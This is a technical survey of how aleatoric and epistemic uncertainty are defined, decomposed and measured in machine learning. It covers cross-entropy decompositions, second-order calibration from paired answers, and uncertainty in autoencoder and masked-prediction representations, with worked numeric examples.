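# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in learned representations, and whether pretraining objectives keep them apart

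## The two kinds of uncertainty and where a representation could hold them

Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers most often distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a prediction, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance that further information could remove. In a common design for AI systems, a large pretrained network turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called a representation, which other programs use as input. If the representation recorded which kind of uncertainty applies to the image or text, all of those programs could use that information. It is hard to determine whether ordinary pretraining produces such representations, partly because researchers disagree about what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean.

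Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing two questions, whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. Looking up the word in a dictionary settles the Swahili question (it means head), but studying past flips doesn't reveal how the next one will land. In an example they borrow from weather forecasting, a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a best guess while having too little data to trust it.

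Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the source of uncertainty matters because people can often refuse a decision, delay it, or reduce their uncertainty first. They accept the argument, often made by Bayesians, that the source may not matter to someone who has to bet immediately. Suppose a hospital's model is uncertain about a scan because its training set contained few scans of that type. The hospital can ask a specialist and collect more such scans. If the model is uncertain because patients with identical scans go on to have different outcomes, more scans of that type will not help, and the doctors have to plan for both outcomes and accept the risk. The same choice arises with language models. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) criticize most methods for computing one total uncertainty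 and using it only to accept or reject an answer, when the system could instead ask the user to clarify a vague request or look something up.

### Encoders, representations and pretraining

An encoder is the part of a neural network that converts an input into a representation, or embedding, which is a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers that summarises the input. Kirchhof (2024), in *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision*, writes the network as f = c ∘ e, where the encoder e maps an image to its vector and a classifier c maps the vector to a label such as "penguin". Training the encoder usually takes most of the data and computing time, so developers train it once on a large general dataset and reuse it for many tasks, from finding similar images to learning new categories from a few examples. The pretraining objective is the loss, or error score, that this first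 round of training minimises. Some objectives train the encoder to place two crops of the same photograph close together and crops of different photographs far apart.

Kirchhof compares two photographs of penguins, one clear and one that could equally show a seal or a beaver. The best a person can do with the second is tentatively label it an aquatic animal. Such images are common. Kirchhof cites a finding that people disagree about the class of 29.9% of the images in ImageNet-1k, a standard benchmark. An ordinary encoder still assigns each photograph one exact point, so according to Kirchhof, programs that use its output receive no information about the ambiguity.

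A vector of several hundred numbers could still carry traces of uncertainty. One direction might separate blurred photographs from sharp ones, or the vector's length might shrink as pictures become harder to interpret. An experimenter can look for such traces with a probe, a small classifier or regression fitted to the frozen vectors.

A distributional encoder represents uncertainty explicitly by outputting a probability distribution over representations, such as a mean and a variance, instead of a single point. *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh, 2023) uses a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. Its density at a point z is proportional to exp(κ μ·z), where μ is the central direction and κ is the concentration. A large κ puts nearly all the probability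 close to μ, so the output is nearly a single point, as in an ordinary encoder. A κ near zero spreads the probability over the whole sphere. The spread for a single input is called the posterior width.

### Splitting total uncertainty into two parts

The standard arithmetic for separating the two kinds works on predictions. Take an input x, an unknown outcome y, and several models that all fit the training data acceptably. Write θ for the weights of one such model. The law of total variance then gives

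Var(y | x) = E over θ [ Var(y | x, θ) ] + Var over θ [ E(y | x, θ) ]

The average variance within the models conventionally stands for aleatoric uncertainty, because each model on its own still treats the outcome as random. The variance between the models' mean predictions stands for epistemic uncertainty, because the models would agree if the data had settled the question. For classification, researchers more often use entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits (a fair coin has 1 bit):

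H(average prediction) = average over θ of H(prediction of model θ) + I(y ; θ | x)

Here the average entropy of the individual models' predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information I, which is how much knowing the right model would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, represents epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question, one with a probability of 0.9 for "yes" and the other with 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of disagreement. Now suppose both models answer 0.5. The total is again 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. The table adds two more cases.

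| Plausible probabilities of "yes" | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information | Variance within models | Variance between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| every value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 1 bit | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 in every row. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin. Someone who knows nothing about its bias and someone who is certain it is fair both assign heads a probability of one half, because averaging over the candidate models erases the epistemic part. The final probability alone therefore doesn't show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic and how much is aleatoric.

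The lower half of the table is also puzzling because mutual information is largest when only two candidates survive, "certainly yes" and "certainly no", and much smaller when every possible bias is still open. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 post in the ICLR Blogposts series, uses the two-candidate case to show how definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as disagreement, it is maximal in this case. Wimmer and colleagues proposed axioms under which it shrinks as candidates drop out, so it would be close to minimal. Others define it by how much training data lay near the input, which the example doesn't specify.

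### Three meanings of uncertainty in a representation

"Uncertainty in a representation" can mean any of three things, and Kirchhof's survey of methods for images covers all of them.

Some researchers use "uncertainty" to mean the ambiguity of a particular input when the encoder's weights are fixed, that is, how many different contents the image is compatible with. Posterior width is meant to capture this.

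Others mean uncertainty about the encoder's weights. Another training run, or another sample of training data, would have produced a different encoder, which might have placed the same image among different neighbours. Researchers estimate this uncertainty by training several networks (a deep ensemble), by switching off random units when the network runs, or by fitting a bell curve around the trained weights. Raw differences between two encoders' vectors do not measure it, because the encoders can differ only by a rotation of the whole space, which changes the coordinates but not the similarities between images.

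Uncertainty can also mean that an input is unfamiliar, with few training examples near it in the representation space. Methods that use this meaning estimate the density of training data around the input's vector and flag the input when that density is low.

A blurred sparrow is ambiguous but familiar if the training set contained many blurred sparrows, while a sharp photograph of a species missing from the training set is unfamiliar but not ambiguous. Weight uncertainty tends to be higher on unfamiliar inputs because nothing in training constrained the weights there, but it can also be low, since several networks trained on the same data can extrapolate in the same mistaken way. Experimenters often mix ambiguity and unfamiliarity unintentionally when they create difficult inputs by corrupting ordinary ones. Kirchhof notes that beyond a certain level of corruption, people count an image as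 out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. A score that rises on such images could therefore reflect either lost detail or unfamiliarity.

### The label depends on what stays fixed

Even a coin toss is aleatoric only from a certain standpoint, since someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman state the general rule that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" make sense only relative to a setting, which consists of the possible inputs, the possible outcomes, the family of models under consideration and the distribution that generates the data. In their example, two classes overlap when the learner sees one feature of each object. Adding a second feature separates the classes, which removes uncertainty that no amount of one-feature data could have removed. But a model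 with more inputs needs more data to fit, so epistemic uncertainty goes up.

The choice of model family causes a similar dispute. If someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, some error remains no matter how much data they collect. According to the ICLR post, some authors call this error aleatoric because more data would not remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call it epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it.

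The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty shifts during a conversation. The ICLR post discusses a chatbot that is uncertain about the right answer halfway through a dialogue. A better model couldn't reduce this uncertainty given only the words exchanged so far, so it seems aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask a follow-up question, which makes it seem epistemic. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues find this confusion in work by Hou and colleagues, who measured how much a clarification would reduce a language model's uncertainty and called the result aleatoric because it came from the data. Hou and colleagues therefore recommend a way to reduce uncertainty that is irreducible by definition. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prefer to call uncertainty epistemic whenever an available experiment, including a question to the user, could reduce it, so the label depends on which experiments are available.

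Papers on representations sometimes use both terms for the same result. Kirchhof and colleagues assume that a hidden vector z generates each image x through a process that may lose information, as when a camera flattens a solid object or motion blurs it. Several values of z could then have produced the same x, and they call the spread of those values aleatoric uncertainty. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, train an encoder that spreads probability over categories, and find that the spread is wide for ambiguous handwritten digits. They call this epistemic uncertainty and credit Kirchhof and colleagues with demonstrating it earlier, in a 2023 paper whose title uses the word "aleatoric".

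Uncertainty about the smudged digit can reasonably be called either epistemic or aleatoric. It is epistemic for a reader who cannot tell which number the writer meant, as with the Swahili word. It is aleatoric, like the uncertainty of a coin flip, for a learner who must predict labels from pixels alone, because identical smudges come with different labels.

Zhang and Carlone (2026), in *FUSE*, use another rule for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They call the spread of the input's embedding aleatoric and the variety among the model's sampled answers epistemic. They justify this with the law of total variance, but they condition on a hidden meaning of the input, where the usual version conditions on the model's weights. They then call the average variance within each meaning epistemic and the variance between meanings aleatoric, which reverses the usual assignment.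 The algebra is sound, but the naming is less convincing because the weights never vary in this calculation. A question with many good answers would draw varied replies even from a model that had nothing left to learn, and under their rule that variety would count as epistemic.

### The case against a two-way split

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that such disputes arise because researchers use two words for too many quantities. They suggest that researchers who measure aleatoric uncertainty usually want the entropy that a model's prediction would still have after unlimited data. But "aleatoric" is also used for the randomness in the process that produced the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, and the average entropy of the plausible models in the decomposition above. These quantities can coincide in special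 cases but generally differ. "Epistemic" is likewise used for the drop in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring, the entropy of the weights, and the mutual information. The entropy of the weights is a particularly poor guide because many settings of the weights can give identical predictions.

Their sharpest criticism is that many papers treat the mutual information as the reducible uncertainty itself, when it is only an estimate. The last row of the table shows how far off the estimate can be. An observer who considers every bias of a coin equally likely computes that 0.28 of the 1 bit of entropy is reducible. If the coin has two heads, enough tosses will bring the entropy down to zero, so the whole bit was reducible. If the coin is fair, the entropy will stay at 1 bit, even though the observer learns a great deal about the coin. The 0.28 is an average over the coins the observer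 thinks possible, and it need not be close to the true value for the actual coin.

Bickford Smith and colleagues measured this error using models simple enough for exact Bayesian calculation, with training sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations. With little data, the mutual information could be a rough estimate of the long-run fall in predictive entropy. It was closer to the amount that one more observation would reveal about the parameters. They suggest that this explains why mutual information works well for choosing which examples to label next, a task with a short horizon.

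Instead of the two labels, Bickford Smith and colleagues start from a decision in which someone chooses an action and suffers a loss that depends on the truth. The uncertainty of a belief is the loss that person expects from the best action under that belief. This definition gives the variance when the loss is squared error and the entropy when it is the logarithmic penalty for probabilistic forecasts. The two standard decompositions therefore correspond to different decisions, which is why they divide the first row of the table differently (about 64% epistemic by variance, 53% by entropy). Reducible uncertainty is the expected fall in this quantity as new data arrive, and irreducible uncertainty is what would remain with infinite data. Computing either requires specifying the loss, the learning method and how the data are gathered. Since nobody has infinite data, Bickford Smith and colleagues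 advise estimating the fall for a realistic amount of it, and checking predictions against outside evidence before trusting a model's own uncertainty.

This is a strong objection to careless measurement but a weaker one to the distinction itself, since their replacement still divides uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts once the setting is explicit. The replacement is awkward to apply to pretrained encoders, because the people who pretrain an encoder do not yet know what decisions others will make with it. The ICLR post, which lists nine competing schools of thought, reaches a milder conclusion and recommends keeping "epistemic" and "aleatoric" as rough labels, provided authors say exactly which quantity they mean and which task it serves.

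### A working convention and the separation test

From here on, this report defines both kinds of uncertainty relative to the input the model receives. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain for someone who knew the true distribution of outcomes given that input. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that distribution, whether because data are scarce or because the model is too simple. Input ambiguity counts as aleatoric, since further training cannot restore detail that the input has lost. Where authors classify it differently, this report calls it input ambiguity. Posterior width, ensemble disagreement and density in representation space are measurements, and only experiments can show which kind of uncertainty each one tracks.

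The relevant experiment is a separation test, which changes one source of uncertainty, holds the other fixed, and checks that only the matching estimate changes. To raise aleatoric uncertainty alone, an experimenter could blur photographs of common animals, provided the training set contained plenty of equally blurred ones. The aleatoric estimate should rise and the epistemic estimate should not change. To raise epistemic uncertainty alone, the experimenter could remove most pictures of one species from the training set, train again, and present the same clear photographs of that species as before. The epistemic estimate should then rise while the aleatoric estimate stays the same.

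Good performance at a single task is not enough to meet this standard. A score may identify ambiguous photographs very well and still rise just as much on unfamiliar ones. Two scores with different names may also rise and fall together, as the ICLR post reports of many existing pairs. Some leakage is unavoidable, because a learner with little data about a species also has little data about how variable its photographs are, so its aleatoric estimate will be less accurate for that species. A fair test therefore repeats the training several times and checks whether the estimate that should have stayed the same shifts consistently. Extra scatter alone would not count as a failure.

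## Why a loss scored on single outcomes cannot tell the two apart

Most pretraining objectives compare a model's prediction with one observed outcome, such as the next word in a text. Such a loss can teach a model accurate probabilities, but it doesn't reward the model for recording whether a probability of one half comes from chance or from ignorance. A loss could reward this distinction if it also used a second, independent outcome for the same input, but few datasets contain one.

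### What cross-entropy adds together

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers and language models. If a model gave the observed outcome y a probability of q(y), its loss is −ln q(y), so a confident mistake costs a great deal. Let p(y) be the true probability of each outcome given the input. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) ln p(y) splits the expected loss in two:

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [ p(y) / q(y) ]

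The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution. Even a perfect prediction incurs it, so it is the irreducible loss. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. It is the reducible loss. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a model predicts 50%. The expected loss is 0.693, of which 0.611 is irreducible and 0.082 is reducible. (With natural logarithms, 0.693 is the same amount as 1 bit.)

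Since the divergence is zero only at the true distribution, a flexible enough model with enough data minimises its expected loss by predicting the true probabilities. Losses with this property are called proper scoring rules. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) uses them to build measures of both kinds of uncertainty. Squared error is another example. If a yes-or-no outcome has true probability p and the model predicts q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², again an irreducible part plus a reducible one.

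A training run measures only the sum of the reducible and irreducible loss. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) point out in *Experts Don't Cheat* that developers generally don't know the entropy of the true process, so they can't tell how much a model could still improve. Finding a model with a lower loss shows that some of the old loss was reducible, but failing to find one doesn't show whether any of the loss is reducible.

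Checking calibration does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A model is calibrated if, among all the inputs to which it gives a 70% chance of "yes", the answer is "yes" 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it gives. As Johnson and colleagues note, a calibrated model may predict 50% heads because it cannot distinguish two coins with opposite biases. That prediction is correct on average but wrong for each coin. The extra error from treating different inputs alike is called the grouping loss. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* that for numerical outcomes, the variance a calibrated model predicts likewise combines the average true variance among the inputs it treats alike with the variance of their true means.

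### Two worlds with the same loss

Two imaginary worlds share a long list of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to one question gives no information about the others. In world A, somebody answers by tossing a fair coin every time a question comes up. In world B, somebody tossed a fair coin once for each question and has reused the result ever since. In either world, a model trains on some of the questions, with one answer to each, and is then given a new one.

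If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its expected loss in either world is −½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q). The minimum is at q = ½, where the loss is ln 2, about 0.693. This loss is entirely irreducible in world A but entirely reducible in world B, because somebody who had read the list of answers would have no loss.

In both worlds, the training data consist of questions paired with the results of independent fair tosses, so no learning algorithm could use them to tell the worlds apart, whatever its loss.

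A loss could instead score two answers to the same question. The second answer is independent of the first in world A but always repeats it in world B.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes, then yes | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of yes, then no | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability of no, then yes | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability of no, then no | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Covariance of the two answers | 0 | 1/4 |
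| Lowest expected loss on the pair | 2 ln 2 = 1.39 | ln 2 = 0.69 |

If we write "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the covariance of the two answers is P(1,1) − P(1)², which is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 in world A and 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 in world B. A model that treats the answers as independent now has twice the lowest possible loss in world B, so training pushes it to represent the difference.

The same calculation works between these extremes. Let π be the true probability of "yes" for a question, and let it vary among questions that the model cannot distinguish. Two independent answers to the same question are both "yes" with probability π², so the covariance across those questions is the average of π² minus the square of the average of π. This is the variance of π, which measures how far the true probabilities lie from the model's single prediction. If half the questions work as in world A and half as in world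 B, P(1,1) is 3/8 and the covariance is 1/8. The total variance is still 1/4, so half of it is epistemic and half aleatoric.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. For every X-ray in some group, a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half that it isn't. With one doctor's verdict per scan, the verdicts split evenly in both cases. If a second doctor independently judges each scan, the two doctors disagree on half the scans when all are ambiguous and on none when all are clear.

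### Why a cleverer loss does not help

Some researchers have tried changing what the model outputs while still scoring it on single outcomes. A second-order predictor outputs a distribution over possible probabilities. For a new question in world A, it should put all its weight on ½, and in world B it should put half on 0 and half on 1. In evidential deep learning, a well-known example, the network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities.

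Suppose a learner's belief about π is the distribution Q, and it reports a distribution R, which is honest if R = Q. The loss depends on R and the single observed answer. Under Q, that answer is "yes" with probability equal to the mean of Q, so the expected loss of any report depends on Q only through its mean. The beliefs appropriate to worlds A and B have the same mean, so any report that minimizes expected loss under one also minimizes it under the other. No loss can therefore make the honest report the single best choice in both worlds.

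*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed how the losses then in use fail. It set two minimum requirements for a learner that estimates a coin's bias from repeated tosses. The learner's expected uncertainty should never rise with more tosses and should fall at some point, and with unlimited tosses its prediction should narrow to the true bias. The simplest second-order loss draws a probability from the reported distribution, scores it against the outcome, and averages over draws. If the score is convex, as cross-entropy and squared error are, reporting only the mean always gives a loss no higher than reporting a spread around it. After three heads in four tosses, the best report is complete certainty that the bias is exactly ¾, which fails the first requirement because the uncertainty is already zero and cannot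 fall with more tosses.

Designers of these methods therefore add a penalty for departing from the uniform distribution, weighted by λ. Bengs and colleagues proved that the first requirement fails if λ is too small and the second fails if it is too large. Their proofs assume a proper and reasonably smooth loss, and they don't rule out a workable range of λ in between, though they argue that tighter bounds would narrow it. They attribute the problem to the loss being computed from one toss, which contains no information about how many came before, even though a very uncertain prediction is appropriate after ten tosses but not after a million. If someone shrank λ as data accumulated, their choice of schedule would determine the uncertainty.

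They also simulated a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, using squared error and between 10 and 100,000 tosses. They measured the spread of the best report on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (a uniform distribution). With λ at zero or 0.00001, the spread was 0 after only 10 tosses. With larger values of λ, the spread fell as tosses accumulated, but after 100,000 tosses of the fair coin it was still 1.58 for λ = 0.1 and 4.87 for λ = 10. The biased coin gave almost the same figures. The choice of λ therefore greatly changed how much ignorance the best report expressed, even when the data were identical.

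Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extended the negative result from particular losses to two broad classes, for both categorical and numerical outcomes. The first class contains losses that are always lower for the report that gives the observed outcome a higher average probability. The second contains losses that are sometimes higher for that report and meet a further condition on their values. They acknowledge that the two classes do not cover every loss. The theorem for the first class is worded too strongly, because the class includes a squared-error loss on the mean of the report, which an honest report does minimise. But every other report with the same mean also minimises it, so this exception gives a learner no incentive to report the spread honestly.

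Epistemic uncertainty can still be estimated from single outcomes, but these results show that the estimate has to come from something other than the loss. Bengs and colleagues conclude that the learner must be Bayesian and start from a prior, which affects how much uncertainty it estimates. The estimate can be badly wrong if the assumptions behind it are wrong. Johnson and colleagues trained several standard methods on a large sample from a curve that combined slow and rapid variation. An ensemble and a Gaussian process (a Bayesian method for fitting curves) gave low uncertainty in a region where they had failed to fit the curve, while evidential deep learning gave high uncertainty in a region where it had fitted well.

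### Training on pairs

Johnson and colleagues change the data instead. They collect two independent answers for each input and train a model with ordinary cross-entropy to predict the first from the input alone, and the second from the input and the first answer. They compare this to copying from a neighbour, which doesn't help a student who already knows the material. How far the model's second prediction shifts towards the first answer therefore measures how much the model did not know.

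Ordinary calibration requires a model's prediction to equal the average true probability across all the inputs it treats alike. Their target, which they call second-order calibration, also requires the model to give the correct variance of those true probabilities, or the covariances when there are several possible answers. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs, so standard training methods apply.

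The epistemic variance for an answer y is

V(y) = P(first is y) × [ P(second is y, given that the first is y) − P(first is y) ]

This quantity is ½ × (½ − ½) = 0 in world A and ½ × (1 − ½) = ¼ in world B. The paper also defines a confidence score, the first probability divided by the second, which is 1 in world A and ½ in world B. For a calibrated pair model, the share of generated answers that the true process would never give is at most 1 minus the average confidence. In world B this bound is ½, which is exactly how often a guess is wrong.

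Their main test used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by more than 50 people. The share of people who chose each label approximates the true probability, so they could compare a model's estimated epistemic variance with its actual squared error. After initial training on a related dataset, the models were trained on half the photographs and tested on the other half. The better of two pair models estimated an average epistemic variance of 0.054, summed over the ten classes, against an actual squared error of 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks estimated 0.014 against an actual 0.053, so it underestimated its error almost fourfold. Both were 94.9% accurate on the original labels.

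In a harder version, the researchers added classes to make the labels more random and scrambled the central pixels to make the pictures harder to learn. The ensemble's estimate was still 0.014, although its actual error had risen to 0.148. The pair model's estimate was 0.153, against an actual error of 0.150. This is strong evidence that the pair model's epistemic estimate tracks its real error. But the changes raised both kinds of uncertainty at once, so the experiment didn't test whether the model can tell them apart.

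The method also works when the answers are sentences. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about numbered digits of π, with early digits appearing more often in training than later ones. The true statements about a digit vary in wording and content, so even a model that has learned the digit gives any particular sentence a low probability. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, its confidence score was 0.25 for a statement that the digit is six and 0.53 for a statement that it is even. Rejecting statements by this score left fewer false ones than filtering by probability or by agreement among samples. The model was imperfectly calibrated, however. Some scores exceeded 1, which cannot happen in a calibrated model, and a few malformed sentences scored around 10,000.

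The two answers must be independent draws. Most datasets hold only one answer per input, and Foglia and colleagues, who extended pair prediction to numerical outcomes, prove that using it twice does not work. Copied answers always agree, so in world A the probability of two "yes" answers becomes ½ and the covariance becomes ¼, just as in world B. In general, the covariance of copied answers equals the total uncertainty, so it cannot separate the two kinds. Further passes over the same training set do not help either, because they repeat old outcomes without drawing new ones.

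### What more answers buy

Pairs of answers to the same question are enough to estimate the variance of the true probabilities, but not their full distribution. Suppose the true probability of "yes" in one group of questions is 0 for a quarter of them, ½ for half and 1 for a quarter. In another group, it is 0.146 for half and 0.854 for half. Both groups have a mean of ½ and a variance of 1/8, so pairs of answers have the same distribution in both. But the average entropy, the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty for classifiers, is 0.5 bits in the first group and 0.6 in the second. Telling these groups apart takes four answers per question.

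Ahdritz and colleagues generalise second-order calibration using a model that outputs a mixture of possible distributions for each input. The model is higher-order calibrated if this mixture matches the mixture of true distributions among all inputs that receive the same output. Its aleatoric estimate then equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over those inputs, and its epistemic estimate equals the average divergence of their true distributions from the mean. The proof requires no assumptions about how the data arose.

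Checking exact higher-order calibration would require knowing the true distributions, but a version of it can be checked with k independent answers per input. With k = 1, this is ordinary calibration. For yes-or-no outcomes, k answers recover the first k moments of the mixture (the averages of π, π² and so on up to the k-th power). Two answers per input are enough to split uncertainty, as measured by squared error, into epistemic and aleatoric parts. The bound on the distance from full higher-order calibration includes a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. For yes-or-no questions, bringing that term down to 0.1 takes 100 answers per input.

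Developers can train on sets of k answers or correct an existing model afterwards. To correct a model, they group inputs by its original prediction, collect k answers for each of a sample of inputs in each group, and use the observed mixture as the new output. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound that Ahdritz and colleagues derive gives about 1,000 inputs per group for pairs of yes-or-no answers. With ten possible answers, it gives about 8,200 inputs per group for pairs and 278,000 for sets of five. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer inputs may be enough for real data.

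*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a model's second-order calibration error from n pairs of yes-or-no answers. The estimation error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many pairs. The paper also proves that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. Both results apply when a little random noise has been added to the model's two outputs, a mean and a variance. Without the noise or some other simplification, the worst-case estimation error may not shrink at all.

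The same calculation can be used to correct a poor uncertainty estimate. Ciosek and colleagues trained an ensemble of 20 networks on only 24 examples, and its stated variance had a correlation of 0.10 with the true variance. A correction fitted to 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74. They also used real crowd labels of weather-related messages, with 20 votes each, to find items on which two new workers would disagree. In the top 5% of items ranked by their corrected score, there were 46.4 disagreements per 100, compared with 30.9 with a correction of the mean alone and 49.8 for a perfect ranking. Because the researchers constructed the model's scores so that neither output alone could identify the ambiguous items, the gap between the two corrections may be smaller in ordinary use.

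*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) defines a weaker condition with a similar name. It calls a second-order model epistemically calibrated if, across the cases where the model outputs a given distribution, outcome frequencies match that distribution's mean. One label per input is enough to test this. But in world A, a model that always reports a probability of ½ with certainty passes, and so does one that always reports an even mixture of probabilities 0 and 1. Hoarau proves that for any model that passes, once the mean is known, the spread does not help predict the outcome. The test can detect unreliable means, but it cannot verify that the reported spread matches real ignorance.

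### Where repeated outcomes exist

Pretraining data rarely have the required form. Ahdritz and colleagues name two favourable settings. Crowdsourcing projects can ask several people about each item, and developers who train a small model to imitate a large one can sample the large model as often as they like. In the second case, though, the pairs reveal only the small model's epistemic uncertainty about the large one. If the large model's answers vary because of its own epistemic uncertainty, that variation counts as aleatoric for the small model. Health outcomes are an unfavourable setting because each happens once per patient. Foglia and colleagues add that experimental scientists routinely repeat measurements, and tested their own method on wind-tunnel data.

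In web text, a short phrase such as "the winner was" has many independent continuations, but a passage of several hundred words usually has only one. Copies of a web page repeat the same continuation, which makes a random choice of words look like a fixed fact. Pages on which several people answer the same question come closer to providing pairs of independent outcomes for the same context, because a language model predicts the later answers with the earlier ones as input. But people who read earlier replies before writing their own do not answer independently, and their agreement can also make a matter of chance look settled.

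Similar inputs can partly substitute for repeated ones. Bengs and colleagues note that ordinary machine learning already treats outcomes at nearby inputs as evidence about each other. But whether two inputs are close enough to share a probability is an assumption, and a model that groups them wrongly will count real differences between them as chance. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs after pretraining, for fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which developers adapt a model to particular tasks. This would require far less data than collecting pairs for pretraining.

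The negative results concern what a loss on single outcomes rewards in a model's output, not what its hidden layers encode. In the strict two-worlds example, the hidden layers could not differ either, because the training data are statistically identical. But in practice, a question about a dice roll is worded differently from one about a person's date of birth, and training text mentions some people thousands of times and others once. A network may compute such differences while making its prediction, even if two questions end up with the same output probabilities. Some experiments on language models do find information in the hidden states that the output lacks.

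## Reconstruction objectives: autoencoders, masked prediction and denoising

An autoencoder compresses an input into a representation and rebuilds the input from it. Developers often make the task harder by hiding parts of the input (masked prediction) or adding random noise to it (denoising). The usual loss is the squared difference between the rebuilt pixels and the originals. Each damaged image comes with only one original, so this loss cannot reward a network for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Some autoencoders also output a spread, which many researchers treat as a measure of uncertainty. These models are simple enough that researchers can work out mathematically what the spread measures, and several experiments have checked the result.

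### What squared error rewards

Let x be a hidden pixel and a the network's prediction of it. Taking every average over images with the same visible part, the expected loss is

E[(x − a)²] = Var(x) + (E[x] − a)²

The first term on the right is irreducible. The second is zero when the prediction equals the conditional mean, the pixel's average value given everything visible. Tachella and Davies (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data*, give the same result for networks that restore damaged images.

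Suppose a hidden pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). The best prediction is 0.5, and the expected squared error is 0.25. Both figures are the same whether the pixel is part of television static or follows a rule the network has failed to learn, such as being white whenever the visible part contains an odd number of white pixels.

A prediction trained with squared error also doesn't show how much total uncertainty there is. If a pixel is always mid-grey, the best prediction is again 0.5, this time with no loss. A classifier's output of 50% shows that the answer is in doubt, but an autoencoder's output of 0.5 could mean either that the pixel is equally likely to be black or white or that it is always grey.

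In a masked image autoencoder, the encoder usually receives only the visible patches of a photograph, and a decoder predicts the pixels in the hidden ones. After pretraining, developers discard the decoder and keep the encoder. The encoder can lower the loss by keeping any information that improves the average prediction, but not by recording how far the real pixels may differ from that prediction. It might still record this variability, because whether a hidden patch contains grass or sky affects both its average colour and how much its pixels vary. A probe could therefore find traces of the variability.

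No published separation test appears to cover masked image autoencoders. Tachella and Davies mention these models only to distinguish them from image restoration. A suitable test would pretrain an autoencoder on images where some patches contain random patterns and others contain predictable but rare ones. It would then fit a probe to the encoder's vectors for some of these patterns and check whether the probe can tell random from rare among the rest.

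### Predicting a variance as well

A decoder can output two numbers for each pixel, a mean m and a variance v. Developers then usually train it with the negative logarithm of a bell curve's density, which is, apart from a constant,

(x − m)² / 2v + ½ ln v

A large v makes errors cheaper but costs something in the second term. For any given m, setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives the best variance:

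v = E[(x − m)²] = Var(x) + (E[x] − m)²

The decoder can now distinguish the grey pixel (variance 0) from the coin-toss pixel (variance 0.25). But the static and the unlearned rule still both get 0.25, because v includes the network's own error. If a pixel's true variance is 0.04 and the predicted mean is off by 0.3, the best v is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, and more than two thirds of that is model error. Even so, many papers call v the aleatoric uncertainty.

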